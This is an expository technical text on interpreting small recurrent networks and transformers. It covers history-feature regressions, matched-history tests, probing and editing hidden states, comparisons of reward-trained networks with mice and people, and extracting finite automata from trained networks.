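Rival explanations may make nearly the same predictions on the test histories. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, encountered this problem in small transformers, which process a whole sequence at once instead of updating a hidden state. They trained the networks on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains and compared the outputs with those of four ideal predictors. Two predictors used the frequencies of single states, and two used the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring states. One predictor of each type estimated these frequencies from the sequence, and the other used them to infer which training chain had produced it. With many training chains, a network's outputs could resemble those of both single-state predictors, because both gave every state nearly equal probability.

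Gibson and colleagues distinguished the rival explanations partly by using sequences from new chains, where identifying a training chain doesn't help. They also replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the output changed. In networks that estimated pair frequencies afresh, the first layer used information from one step back. The second layer then located earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieved what had followed them. This is much closer to the conditional score described earlier than to a bigram occurrence score, but a GLM's fit could easily fail to show the difference.

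The histories may also vary too little to reveal a memory. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a device that outputs 1 only if its current and previous inputs are both 0. It has to store one bit when its inputs are random, but given an endless string of 1s, it stays in one of its two states and appears to have no memory. They measure a device's memory by how evenly it spreads its time over its states, and take the largest value that any input can produce so that the measure doesn't depend on the input. A researcher with a GRU can do something similar by searching for sequences that make the features and the network's outputs vary as widely as possible.

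A copy can fit well on average and still be wrong after the histories that matter. Suppose the network's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a copy matches them exactly except after one history in a hundred, where it gives −1.5 instead of 1.5. After those histories its probability is 0.18 instead of 0.82, but its overall $R^2$ is still 0.96. If those histories are the only ones that reveal whose turn it is in task 3, the copy has missed the state that the task depends on. Listing the largest errors and looking for what they have in common helps, as does reporting the score separately for long runs, recent switches and the start of the game.

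Finally, a model may predict actions well by using a shortcut. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, trained models on unlabelled recordings of many policies to predict actions and to form a code for the policy behind each recording. Models that read the recent history could predict actions accurately from local correlations, but their codes did not separate the policies when the situations changed. In long recordings of a simulated hopping robot, these codes became less reliable, while codes fitted to the whole relation between situation and action still identified the policy perfectly.

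In the bit game, a GLM with lagged guesses can fit a GRU well even if the GRU ignores its guess input. Suppose the GRU tracks some slow quantity that is missing from the feature list, so that it guesses 1 with probability 0.8 for long stretches and 0.2 for others. Its last ten guesses then indicate which stretch it is in, which helps predict its next guess. Feeding the GRU random guesses in place of its own fixes this, because the random guesses can predict its output only if it uses them.

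### Matched histories

A more direct test of sufficiency is to find pairs of different histories with nearly equal features and check whether the network responds similarly to both. The table shows two such pairs, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and all scores starting at 0.

| Feature | 0000000011 | 1000100101 | 00000000101 | 10001001001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $Q_1$ | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
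| Run length | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternation score | 0.210 | 0.797 | 0.657 | 0.648 |
| Outcome two before the last | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ten-bit histories match in their unigram scores and last outcome, so a unigram model makes almost the same prediction after both. If the network's probabilities differ, it must use something else, such as alternation or run length. The eleven-bit histories also match in alternation and run length. Each of the four bigram scores differs by at most 0.01 between them, so a bigram GLM with no weight larger than 4 gives log-odds that differ by less than 0.08. If the network's log-odds differ by much more than that, its state holds information that the bigram model leaves out.

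Next, a researcher can give the network the same further inputs after each history and compare the outputs again. The difference between a matched pair's recency scores is multiplied by 0.7 at each step, so the small gap between the outputs should fade if the features are sufficient. A gap that appears later is evidence that the network's state distinguishes the histories in a way the features do not. The rats described earlier would show this pattern, because an error temporarily hides the effect of their tally of repetitions. Five further bits allow only 32 continuations, so the researcher can try them all and report the average and the largest gap at each step.

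One pair could be a fluke, so the test needs many. The 32,768 sequences of 15 bits form about 537 million pairs. Sorting the sequences by their features puts close matches near each other, which avoids comparing every pair. Some of the pairs should come from real games, because a network may respond to very unusual sequences in accidental ways.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) uses a closely related test for models that generate sequences, in settings where researchers know the true state. Its compression metric measures whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Its distinction metric measures whether the model recovers the continuations that separate sequences leading to different states. For example, a model of a Connect-4 variant might always give the seven columns equal probability. Most of its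 moves would be legal, because columns take a while to fill, but it would recover none of the continuations that distinguish one position from another.

When the features replace the true state, one of the two metrics uses pairs of histories with the same features to test whether the features are sufficient. The other uses pairs that differ in only one feature to test whether the policy needs that feature. If changing the alternation score never changes the output, either immediately or after any continuation, the score is not part of the minimal state.

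### Decoding the past from the hidden state

All these tests use only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also examine the hidden state directly, using a probe that tries to recover a fact about the past, such as the bit from five steps ago.

In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) trained decoders to recover earlier characters from the hidden state of networks that predict the next character of a text, using a separate decoder for each number of steps back. In a GRU trained on Shakespeare, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and some letters stayed recoverable for longer than others. How well the hidden state preserved a letter was only weakly related to how well the network predicted it. The network predicted q poorly, but its hidden state preserved q comparatively well, perhaps because q nearly determines the next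 letter. The network predicted y well, but its hidden state preserved y comparatively poorly.

The decoders in that study usually had at least as many parameters as the recurrent layer and its input weights combined. Such a decoder can extract information that the network's own readout cannot. The bit-game GRU computes its guess only from the weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$, so changing the hidden vector $h$ doesn't affect the current guess if $w \cdot h$ stays the same. Because the GRU has seven units, six of the seven independent directions in which $h$ can change have no effect on the current guess.

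Those six directions may still affect later outputs, because the next update mixes them into the direction that the readout uses. So the network uses a piece of stored information if changing only that information would change some present or later output. Decoding can't establish this because it reads the state without changing it.

### Editing the hidden state

An intervention changes the hidden state and then lets the network continue running. A useful intervention replaces only the part of the state thought to hold one feature. If that part does hold the feature, the network should then behave as if only that feature of the history had changed. Replacing the whole state with one from another history cannot test this, because the network must then behave as it would after that other history.

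A history-feature model predicts how much an edit to the network's state should change its output. Suppose the GLM gives $Q_1$ a weight of 4 with $\alpha = 0.3$, and an edit raises the stored value of $Q_1$ by 0.1. The log-odds should immediately be 0.4 higher than without the edit, then 0.28 higher after the next bit and about 0.20 higher after the one after that. If the effect doesn't fade in this way, the edited quantity is not the recency score, even if a probe can read the score from it accurately.

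A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong place. For example, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Even the smallest network, with 48 units, repeated 95% of the sequences without a mistake.

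They first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace, a set of directions in the hidden vector reserved for that position. They trained a search for these subspaces and tested them by swapping their contents between two sequences. If the guess was right, the network should repeat a mixture of the two sequences. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the share of edits that worked.

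| Hidden units | One subspace per symbol | One subspace per pair | Edit by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Both searches failed in the small networks, although the information had to be there. The update gates provided a clue. They closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each new symbol entered the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before. A symbol had the same direction wherever it occurred, and its magnitude encoded its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. When the network starts to repeat the sequence, the first symbol dominates the readout. The network outputs it, receives it back as input and subtracts it, which leaves the second symbol as the largest.

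To test this account, Csordás and colleagues replaced one symbol with another by adding the difference between their directions, scaled for the position (the magnitude edits in the table). When they fixed two of the learned scaling parameters as a control, only 21% of the edits worked. Ordinary probes for reading the whole sequence at once, including nonlinear probes, also failed on the 64-unit networks, but a probe designed to peel off the layers was 98% accurate.

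The magnitude edit also worked on the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces, so its success doesn't show that magnitude is the only code a network uses. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit works there because the gates of large networks also close in order, which the learned scales can imitate.

The result matters for recency scores, which also store many past symbols along one direction at different magnitudes, but give the latest symbol the largest one. If the bit-game GRU keeps such scores, a search for a separate direction for each past bit could fail even though those bits affect the network's guesses. It would be better to look for the score itself and then edit it.

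### Do reward-trained networks hold a belief state?

Decoding results often suggest that a network has learned the ideal summary for its task. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stricter test. It treats the network and an ideal agent as two machines and checks whether each can simulate the other. Machine A simulates machine B if some map from B's states to A's states preserves both the outputs and the transitions between states.

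Recurrent networks were trained on ten prediction tasks, such as guessing the bias of a coin, and on four tasks in which an agent chooses between two sources of uncertain reward. The networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents for these tasks. Small networks were then trained to translate between the recurrent networks' states and the ideal agents' states. They showed that the ideal agent could simulate the trained network well, but the reverse often failed.

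The likely reason is that the trained networks kept distinctions that the task doesn't need. For a coin of unknown bias, only the numbers of heads and tails matter, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the ideal agent in the same state. A recurrent network may end up in a different state after each sequence. A map from the ideal agent's state to the network's can return only one vector for both sequences, perhaps a compromise between the two network states, and the network's readout may give a wrong answer from it. Mikulik and colleagues point out that training doesn't reward a network for keeping its state minimal.

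In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the test to six kinds of task in which the agent can't see the full situation. They compared networks trained only on reward with networks of similar design whose recurrent part learned to predict the next observation and reward. Each network had 256 recurrent units, followed by a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units that fed the policy.

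When choosing between two sources of reward, both kinds of network earned close to the maximum. The ideal state for this task is the number of tries and wins for each source. Kuo and colleagues used it to predict the values in the narrow layer, with a mean squared error of 0.054 for the reward-trained networks and 0.008 for the others. It predicted the 256 recurrent units poorly in both kinds of network. Near-perfect play is therefore weak evidence that a network's internal state matches the ideal state.

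The extra distinctions may not affect behaviour much. In a version of the task where the chances of reward changed over time, Kuo and colleagues replaced the narrow layer's values with those predicted from the belief state, and both kinds of network still earned nearly as much reward. But the replacement could have changed individual actions that made little difference to the reward.

A harder task showed the gap between stored and used information. The agent had six turns and eleven options. One of the first ten options gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the exact amount identified the option worth 5. The best plan was to try the eleventh option first and then choose the option worth 5 on every remaining turn. The reward-trained networks learned to try the eleventh option first but did not use the information consistently.

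However, the answer was mostly present in their recurrent units. A probe recovered the belief state from these units with an average error of 0.005, though this varied a good deal between training runs. Probing the narrow layer that fed the policy gave an error of 0.065. Assigning equal probability to all ten options gives an error of 0.09 once the answer is known. Much of the information in the recurrent units was therefore lost before the policy could use it.

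Mikulik and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues both found that, in some tasks, a probe could map the recurrent states of an untrained network to the ideal states with low error. As in reservoir computing, the random network already stores its past inputs, and a flexible enough map can turn them into almost any summary. A probe's score on a trained network therefore means little unless it is compared with the same probe's score on an untrained one.

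### How small is small enough?

Even a GRU with seven hidden units may be too large to understand completely from its weights. With two inputs, it has 218 parameters. The two gates and the proposed value each use 14 input weights, 49 recurrent weights and 7 constants, which makes 210, and the readout adds 8.

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) gives an idea of how hard that would be. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to explain neural networks, released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Many are recurrent networks without gates, trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. By January 2026, the largest network the Center's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next largest they had studied in depth had 432 parameters and 16 hidden units and took sequences of ten numbers. They had failed to understand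 it fully.

Their demanding standard requires an explanation to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples and counting the successes. Hilton counts a network as fully understood only if the explanation leaves no more surprise, measured in bits, than the optimisation used to select the network. For the 432-parameter network, even an estimate as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of compute would be a major breakthrough.

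The bit-game GRU is between these two networks in size, and its gates make each update more complicated. A history-feature model avoids this difficulty by describing which distinctions between histories affect the outputs, without explaining how the 218 parameters produce those outputs.

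## History regressions on networks that learn from reward

In a two-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which gives a reward with an unknown probability. In many versions, these probabilities change without warning. The player sees only the outcome of the chosen option, so their choices determine what they find out, unlike in the bit game, where every bit appears whatever the player guesses. The history therefore has to include both choices and rewards.

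### The standard regression

Write $c_{t-k}$ for the choice $k$ trials ago, coded as +1 for left and −1 for right, and $r_{t-k}$ for its reward, coded as 1 or 0. The standard regression is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(u_k\,c_{t-k} + v_k\,c_{t-k}\,r_{t-k}\right)$$

The product $c_{t-k}\,r_{t-k}$ is +1 after a rewarded left choice, −1 after a rewarded right choice and 0 after no reward. With $K = 5$ the model has 11 weights. It can approximate the decaying traces described earlier, but its weights can also take any other shape.

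As in some of the lever-press regressions, $v_k$ measures only the extra effect of the reward, so the weights are easy to misread. A player who is as likely to repeat after a reward as to switch after no reward might have $u_1 = -1$ and $v_1 = 2$. Looking only at $u_1$ would wrongly suggest that this player tends to switch even after a reward.

### Whose state does the regression describe?

Researchers fit this regression to two kinds of network. Some networks learn to earn rewards, and the regression then describes the network's own solution to the task. Others learn to predict the choices of people or animals, like the GRU trained on guesses in the bit game. A regression that reproduces one of these networks describes a model of the person or animal, who may make choices in a different way.

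*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* compared how well models predict choices with how they respond to ablation, using simulated players whose rule was known. The players chose among four options whose rewards drifted, and in one condition they responded only to rewards, with no built-in habit of repeating choices. A language model fine-tuned on their choices predicted new players well, with an average loss of 0.392 nats per choice, against 0.356 for the true rule and 1.386 for random guessing. Replacing each player's past rewards with another player's, while keeping the past choices unchanged, raised the true rule's loss by 2.067 nats, but the language model's by only 0.194 and a GRU's by 0.458.

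Past choices already reflect past rewards, so the networks could predict well without relying much on the rewards. A regression distilled from such a network would probably understate the role of reward, even if it matched the network closely.

A network fitted to many people may also contain information that no single person uses. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, give the example of a group in which some people learn quickly and others slowly. The network can infer which type someone is from their early choices, keep this in part of its state, and use it to predict their later choices.

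### Mice and networks on the same task

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, fitted the same five-trial regression to seven mice and to five recurrent networks trained for reward. The mice licked a left or right spout for water. On each trial, the apparatus loaded the two spouts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.525 and 0.175, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. A loaded spout stayed loaded until the mouse chose it, as in the experiment by López-Yépez and colleagues.

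Each network had 50 recurrent units for choosing actions and 50 for estimating future reward, all without gates. It trained for 300 sessions of 500 trials each. Its weights changed only between sessions, so anything it learned within a session about which side was better had to be in its hidden state.

Both mice and networks learned to favour the side that had recently given a reward, so their reward weights were positive. Unlike the mice, the networks also developed negative choice weights, which means they tended to move away from recent choices.

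The loading rule explains why the networks' habit increases reward. If a spout's loading probability is $A$ and the player last chose it $m$ trials ago, the chance that water is waiting there is $1-(1-A)^m$. With probabilities of 0.525 and 0.175, a player who keeps choosing the better side should try the other one on the fourth trial after last choosing it, when the chance of water there reaches 0.54. With 0.6 and 0.1, the other side becomes the better choice only on the ninth trial. The mice mostly chose the side with the higher loading probability, even though they had spent about two weeks on a task that rewarded only alternation.

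A five-trial regression can represent a return to the poorer side after four trials but not after nine, because the last visit is then outside its window. The regression is a fair way to compare mice with networks, but it doesn't show that five trials of history are a sufficient state for either. Hattori and colleagues also fitted it to the networks' sampled choices, which treats mice and networks alike but adds sampling noise.

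They also used the regression to follow learning. They treated the five reward weights from each session as a vector and measured the angle between vectors from different sessions, which depends on the pattern of weights across trials but not on their overall size. In both mice and networks, the angle between neighbouring sessions started large and shrank, so both settled on a stable way of combining past rewards. The group had used three kinds of history term instead of two in earlier work on the same task. They now advise against that version because its terms are collinear, the same problem as in the lever-press regression described earlier.

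### When one past trial is too little

Researchers drew the wrong conclusion from a shorter summary of another reward-trained network. Its task had two stages. Each of two actions usually led to its own second-stage state but sometimes to the other action's state, and the chance of reward in each state reversed from time to time. The researchers had concluded that the network planned ahead with a model of the task, based on how often it repeated an action after each type of trial and on its prediction errors.

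Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) point out in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* that other strategies can produce the same patterns. They trained a network on a task of this kind and plotted the change in its log-odds on each trial against their value before the trial, with a separate curve for each combination of action, state and reward. The curves resembled Bayesian inference about which state was currently better much more than they resembled the planning model.

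The plot also shows whether the log-odds are a sufficient state. If they were all the network stored, each combination of starting log-odds and input would produce exactly one change in log-odds. Instead, each combination produced several changes, which formed parallel curves that depended on earlier inputs. The network therefore stored other information about those inputs. Since this information affected its later action probabilities, it belongs to the network's minimal state.

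### What a linear model missed in people

Dezfouli and colleagues compared a history regression with a recurrent network as models of people's choices. They tested 34 healthy volunteers, 34 people with depression and 33 with bipolar disorder. Participants pressed one of two buttons to win snacks in twelve 40-second blocks, averaging over 100 presses per block. The better button gave a snack 25%, 12.5% or 8% of the time, and the other gave one 5% of the time.

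For each group, Dezfouli and colleagues trained a long short-term memory network, an older type of gated recurrent network. Their regression had terms for the choice, the reward and the product of the two on each past trial. Cross-validation favoured a window of 18 trials, which gives 55 weights. They fitted both models to people's choices, so they measured what the regression missed in people, not how closely it matched the network. On people left out of the fitting, the regression's loss was higher than the network's by 0.069 nats per choice in the healthy group, 0.107 in the depression group and 0.128 in the bipolar group.

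Healthy people and people with depression were about 11 percentage points less likely to repeat a press if it had just earned a reward, and the regression did capture this drop. Standard reinforcement-learning models can't reproduce it, because in them a reward always makes the same choice more likely. The regression could give recent rewards a negative weight and earlier ones a positive weight, so it also reproduced how the drop shrank when the button had already produced several rewards.

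The regression missed two effects of run length. In the healthy group, the chance of staying with a button fell by about half a percentage point with each further press. People with bipolar disorder tended to follow a short run on one button with a similarly short run on the other, and people with depression did so to a lesser degree. The regression could produce some switching on every press, but it didn't reproduce the matching of longer runs. Dezfouli and colleagues thought that capturing this would probably require interactions among the lagged terms, which would make the model hard to read. A history-feature model might need only two more features, the lengths of the current run and the previous one, each signed by the last choice. But a researcher would have to suspect that run lengths matter before adding them.

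The network had learned the matching, but the first test failed to show it. Dezfouli and colleagues froze the weights and fed in ten right presses followed by twenty left presses. The previous run was always ten presses long, so this sequence could not show what happens after a short one. They noticed the problem because patients often switched back immediately, while the simulations did not show this. When they tried a sequence that ended in right, left, right, left, the networks for the two patient groups kept switching and the healthy group's network settled on one button.

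### Which memory the simpler models lacked

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) replaced the parts of a standard reinforcement-learning model with neural networks to find out whether the model lacked features or combined them badly. The 862 participants played 4,134 games in total, each with 150 choices among four options whose payoffs drifted between roughly 1 and 100 points. The table shows the share of new people's choices that each model predicted correctly. Random guessing would get 25%.

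| Model | What it can remember | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | A value for each option, and the last choice | 60.6% |
| Learned update rules | The same | 60.8% |
| Learned rules with context | The same, but each update can depend on all the options | 65.4% |
| Separate memories | A recurrent memory for rewards and another for choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | One recurrent memory for everything | 68.3% |

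Nearly all of the improvement came from giving the updates more information about the past. Replacing the fixed formulas with update rules that could take any form barely helped. In the model with separate memories, parts of the reward memory depended only on the last few rewards, while others depended on the whole game. The component that varied most controlled how strongly the size of a reward affected the value of the option that produced it.

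To check these models, Eckstein and colleagues had each one play the game, then fitted the same 20-trial history regression to its choices and to people's. In people, the influence of past trials faded slowly and unevenly, and among the hybrid models only the one with separate memories reproduced this. People chose the same option 6.9 times in a row on average. The model with separate memories came close, at 7.5, while the model with learned update rules but no extra memory averaged 4.5.

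Their regression does not separate the effects of choice and reward well. Its inputs were the points earned from the option in question and the points earned from any other option. Nearly every choice earned some points, so the first input was large only when the person had chosen that option. Either a habit of repeating choices or a response to reward could therefore raise that input's weight.

Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to all participants, so part of the advantage of a richer memory could come from detecting differences between people. Their further analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the main results, but it may still contribute.

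### Limiting the network instead of the features

Instead of adding and removing features, a researcher can limit the network's own memory and see how little it needs.

Ji-An and colleagues trained GRUs with very few units on the choices of individual animals and people. Across six tasks and eight datasets, these networks predicted choices better than standard models with the same number of changing variables. Two units were enough to match larger networks for monkeys learning which of two options was better and for rats on a two-stage task. Networks for mice needed four units on a harder version of the two-stage task, in which the links between actions and states also reversed. For people, on tasks with more options or more stages, the best networks had 5 to 20 units.

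The number of units needed is an estimate of how many summaries of the past the behaviour depends on. A history-feature model can be used to estimate something similar, but it requires a list of features. The count measures something different from the size of a minimal state, because one unit holds a continuous number and could in principle distinguish every history, as a recency score does. A GRU's update equation limits what a single unit can do in practice, so another architecture might give a different count.

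Small networks can also reveal a rule nobody has proposed. In a two-unit network fitted to one monkey's choices, each unit tracked the value of one option. When the chosen option went unrewarded, its value moved towards the other option's value, instead of towards zero as the researchers had expected. Adding this rule to a standard model brought its predictions close to the network's.

The drawback is that the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials from each subject before they outperformed standard models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this number by distillation. They trained a large network on all the subjects, then trained a small one to match its probabilities for a single subject. For the mice on the harder task, this cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. The small network is a distilled copy of a recurrent network and has no hand-picked features, but it may inherit patterns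 that the large one learned from other subjects.

A disentangled recurrent network limits the flow of information instead of the number of units. Each memory variable has its own small network to update it, and training adds a penalty for the information that passes into and between these parts. A connection stays open only if its information improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Liu, Miller and Seo (2024), in *Discovering cognitive models in a competitive mixed-strategy game*, trained such networks on data from three monkeys playing matching pennies. A monkey earned juice when its choice matched that of a computer opponent, which looked for patterns in the monkey's play and exploited them.

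For one monkey, training left four memory variables, and they resemble hand-made history features:

- The first changed slowly with the monkey's own choices, like a unigram recency score.
- The second did the same for the opponent's choices, which the network could infer from the monkey's choice and whether it earned juice.
- The third grew quickly while the monkey repeated a choice and moved back towards zero when it switched, much like a run length with a sign.
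- The fourth combined the third with the last reward. It pushed the monkey to switch after a streak, especially if the last choice had failed.

The fourth variable is an interaction between run length and the last outcome, which a standard lag regression leaves out. The method found this interaction without anyone specifying it, but Liu and colleagues still had to work out what each variable meant from plots of its updates. The number of variables that remain also depends on the size of the penalty, which they chose by how well the network predicted held-out data. They had not yet tested their interpretations by altering the variables.

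Unlike a history-feature model, neither method provides features with known meanings that a researcher can remove one at a time. Combining the approaches seems sensible. A researcher could use a restricted network to find the number of variables, propose a named feature for each, and check whether a GLM on those features reproduces the network's probabilities.

### Programs written by AI

In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the memory rules as computer code. Their system repeatedly edits short programs that predict a subject's next choice and keeps the ones that predict best. A second stage simplifies these programs while keeping the fit at or above a set level. They ran the system on five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies.

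The best-fitting programs predicted choices about as well as recurrent networks overall, though slightly worse on the human data. They were long and repetitive. The simplest programs were 59% as complex as the researchers' hand-written models, by a measure that counts variables and operations. Of the 58 programs tested, 54 predicted significantly better than the hand-written models.

Kasenberg and colleagues also used lagged regressions as a check. They ran the programs on each task and compared regressions fitted to the simulated choices with those fitted to the real ones. The best-fitting programs closely matched the real pattern, while the hand-written models missed many of its features.

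The researchers also used regressions to test predictions they had made from reading the code. In the programs that modelled people choosing among four options, the value of the chosen option appeared to change gradually, as in standard models. When the researchers removed parts of the programs, they found that replacing the old value with the latest reward worked just as well. The values of the other options drifted towards a recent average of all rewards.

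This makes an unusual prediction. Suppose someone has just chosen the same option twice and earned $r_{t-2}$ and then $r_{t-1}$. In a standard model with a learning rate of $\alpha$, the option's value includes

$$\alpha\,r_{t-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,r_{t-2}$$

so both rewards encourage a third choice. In the discovered programs, $r_{t-1}$ has replaced $r_{t-2}$ in the option's own value, but $r_{t-2}$ still raises the average towards which the other options drift. The older reward should therefore encourage switching. Kasenberg and colleagues designed a lagged regression to look for this and found it in the human data.

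Eckstein and colleagues had found a similar effect in the same kind of task, where people were more likely to stay with an option if its reward had just risen than if it had just fallen. They suggested that people act as if the rise will continue, whereas the programs produce the effect by overwriting one value and raising the others. A negative weight on the older reward fits both explanations, so the regression alone can't distinguish between them.

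Some of the programs also included a tendency to repeat the same choice, which disappeared as soon as the person chose something else. Standard models predict that the longer a person's run of choosing one option, the more likely they are to return to it afterwards. These programs predict the opposite for runs beyond a certain length, and the data matched their prediction. This effect depends on the previous run, as does the run matching that Dezfouli and colleagues' regression missed. Both checks used existing data, and Kasenberg and colleagues regard the programs as hypotheses that still need to be tested in new experiments.

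### Choices that better models don't predict

A regression on people's choices may leave a lot unexplained because it lacks a feature or because the choices themselves are partly random. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for the limit on how well choices can be predicted, using data from 1,392 people who chose between two slot machines. After four instructed plays, each person had either one free choice or six. People with six choices had more reason to explore, and their first free choice was harder to predict.

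If this extra variability followed some complicated rule, flexible networks should have predicted it better and narrowed the gap, but the gap barely changed. Seven types of network, including GRUs and transformers, fit the choices better than a logistic regression when the networks were given the player's identity. Their pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of fit based on likelihood, was 0.31 to 0.39, against 0.22 for the regression. But they predicted 81.9% of first choices in the short games and 75.9% in the long ones, a gap of 6.0 percentage points, compared with 6.1 points for logistic regressions fitted to each person separately.

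The gap also remained when recurrent networks could carry information from one game to the next, and when Luo and colleagues used only each person's first game. They conclude that exploration is substantially random, but factors missing from the models' data, such as lapses of attention, could explain part of the gap. Much of the networks' advantage seems to have come from being given each player's identity. Without it, they were about as accurate as a single logistic regression fitted to everyone, at 81.1% against 80.7% in short games and 73.1% against 73.2% in long ones.

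A regression fitted to people's choices, unlike one fitted to a network's probabilities, should be judged against the best flexible network on the same data, because it may be impossible to predict people's choices perfectly.

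## Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks

Regression on history features can only find kinds of memory that someone has specified as features. Extracting a finite automaton, the second of the two strategies, needs no list of features. If the extraction succeeds, the automaton is a complete description of the network's minimal state. The hard part is deciding when two histories share a state. Different methods compare the network's hidden vectors, its outputs, or both.

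### Parity by hand

A network with two hidden units can compute parity exactly. Call the units $a$ and $b$, start both at 0, and update them together on each input bit $x$:

$$a \leftarrow \max(0,\; a+b-x) \qquad\qquad b \leftarrow \max(0,\; x-a-b)$$

The output is $a+b$, which is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even.

To extract automata from their parity networks, van Rossem and Saxe start from the initial vector, feed in each symbol, and count every new vector as a new state. The initial vector is (0, 0). A 0 leaves it unchanged, and a 1 turns it into (0, 1). From (0, 1), a 0 leads to (1, 0) and a 1 leads back to (0, 0). From (1, 0), a 0 changes nothing and a 1 leads to (0, 0). No new vectors appear, so the automaton is complete.

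| Hidden vector | Output | Next vector after 0 | Next vector after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | even | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | odd | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | odd | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The machine has three states, although parity needs only two. When the count is odd, the network also stores whether the last bit was a 1 or a 0, which never affects its output.

Minimisation removes such distinctions. It first groups the states that have the same output, then splits any group in which some symbol takes two members to different groups, repeating until no group splits. Here the groups are {(0, 0)} and {(0, 1), (1, 0)}. Both odd vectors go to the odd group on a 0 and to the even group on a 1, so neither group splits and the result is the two-state parity machine.

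In most trained networks, unlike this one, two histories rarely lead to exactly the same vector, so the procedure would list a new state for nearly every history. Practical methods need a rule for treating slightly different vectors as one state.

### Clustering the hidden vectors

In the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and colleagues divided the space of hidden vectors into regions and made each region a state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested a later version of this method. It takes a trained network, a set of strings and a number of clusters $k$, and returns an automaton:

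1. Run the network on the strings and record the hidden vector after every symbol.
2. Group the vectors into $k$ clusters, each of which becomes a state.
3. For each cluster and symbol, count which clusters come next and keep only the most common one.
4. Minimise the machine.

The early work divided the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which produces far too many regions in a large network. With two intervals per unit, 7 units give 128 regions and 50 units give more than a thousand trillion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this method on networks with 50 or more units. After 1,000 seconds the extraction was still incomplete and had often produced over 60,000 states.

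Wang and colleagues instead used k-means, which places $k$ centres to minimise the squared distances from the vectors to their nearest centres. The number of regions no longer depends on the number of units, but the researcher has to choose $k$, and matching it to the number of states in the smallest correct machine may not work. Parity needs two states, but $k=2$ fails for the network above because each of the odd vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 0), is closer to (0, 0) than to the other. On random bits, the best two clusters put (0, 0) together with one of the odd vectors, which mixes even and odd counts. If that vector is (1, 0), the extracted machine wrongly outputs "even" after the string 10. If it is (0, 1), the machine never leaves its starting state and always outputs "even". With $k=3$ the extraction works, and minimisation then gives the correct two states.

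The Tomita grammars, seven small rules from 1982 for accepting or rejecting binary strings, have become the standard benchmark. Wang and colleagues trained ten networks on each grammar and tried every $k$ from 3 to 15, for 130 extractions per grammar. On average, 75% of these gave a perfectly accurate automaton. The rate ranged from 100% for the grammar that accepts only strings of 1s to 50% for the grammar that forbids an odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s.

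Small values of $k$ caused many of the failures. The training strings all had at least three symbols, and the networks learned this limit along with the grammar. The automata for three of the grammars therefore needed one or two more states than the textbook versions.

An older objection to clustering is that two nearby hidden vectors can diverge exponentially as the network reads more symbols. A cluster's transitions would then seem random even though the network is deterministic. Wang and colleagues found that starting their networks from random hidden vectors made little difference once $k$ was large enough. But step 3 would hide the apparent randomness, because it discards the less common transitions.

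Wang and colleagues trained a network on the grammar that forbids 000. After 40 passes through the training data, it classified every test string of up to 15 symbols correctly. On strings of 200 symbols, it was right less than 1% of the time, while the automaton extracted from it was always right. Wang and colleagues see extraction as a possible way to improve on recurrent networks, but the automaton was a poor copy of this network because the two disagreed on more than 99% of the long strings.

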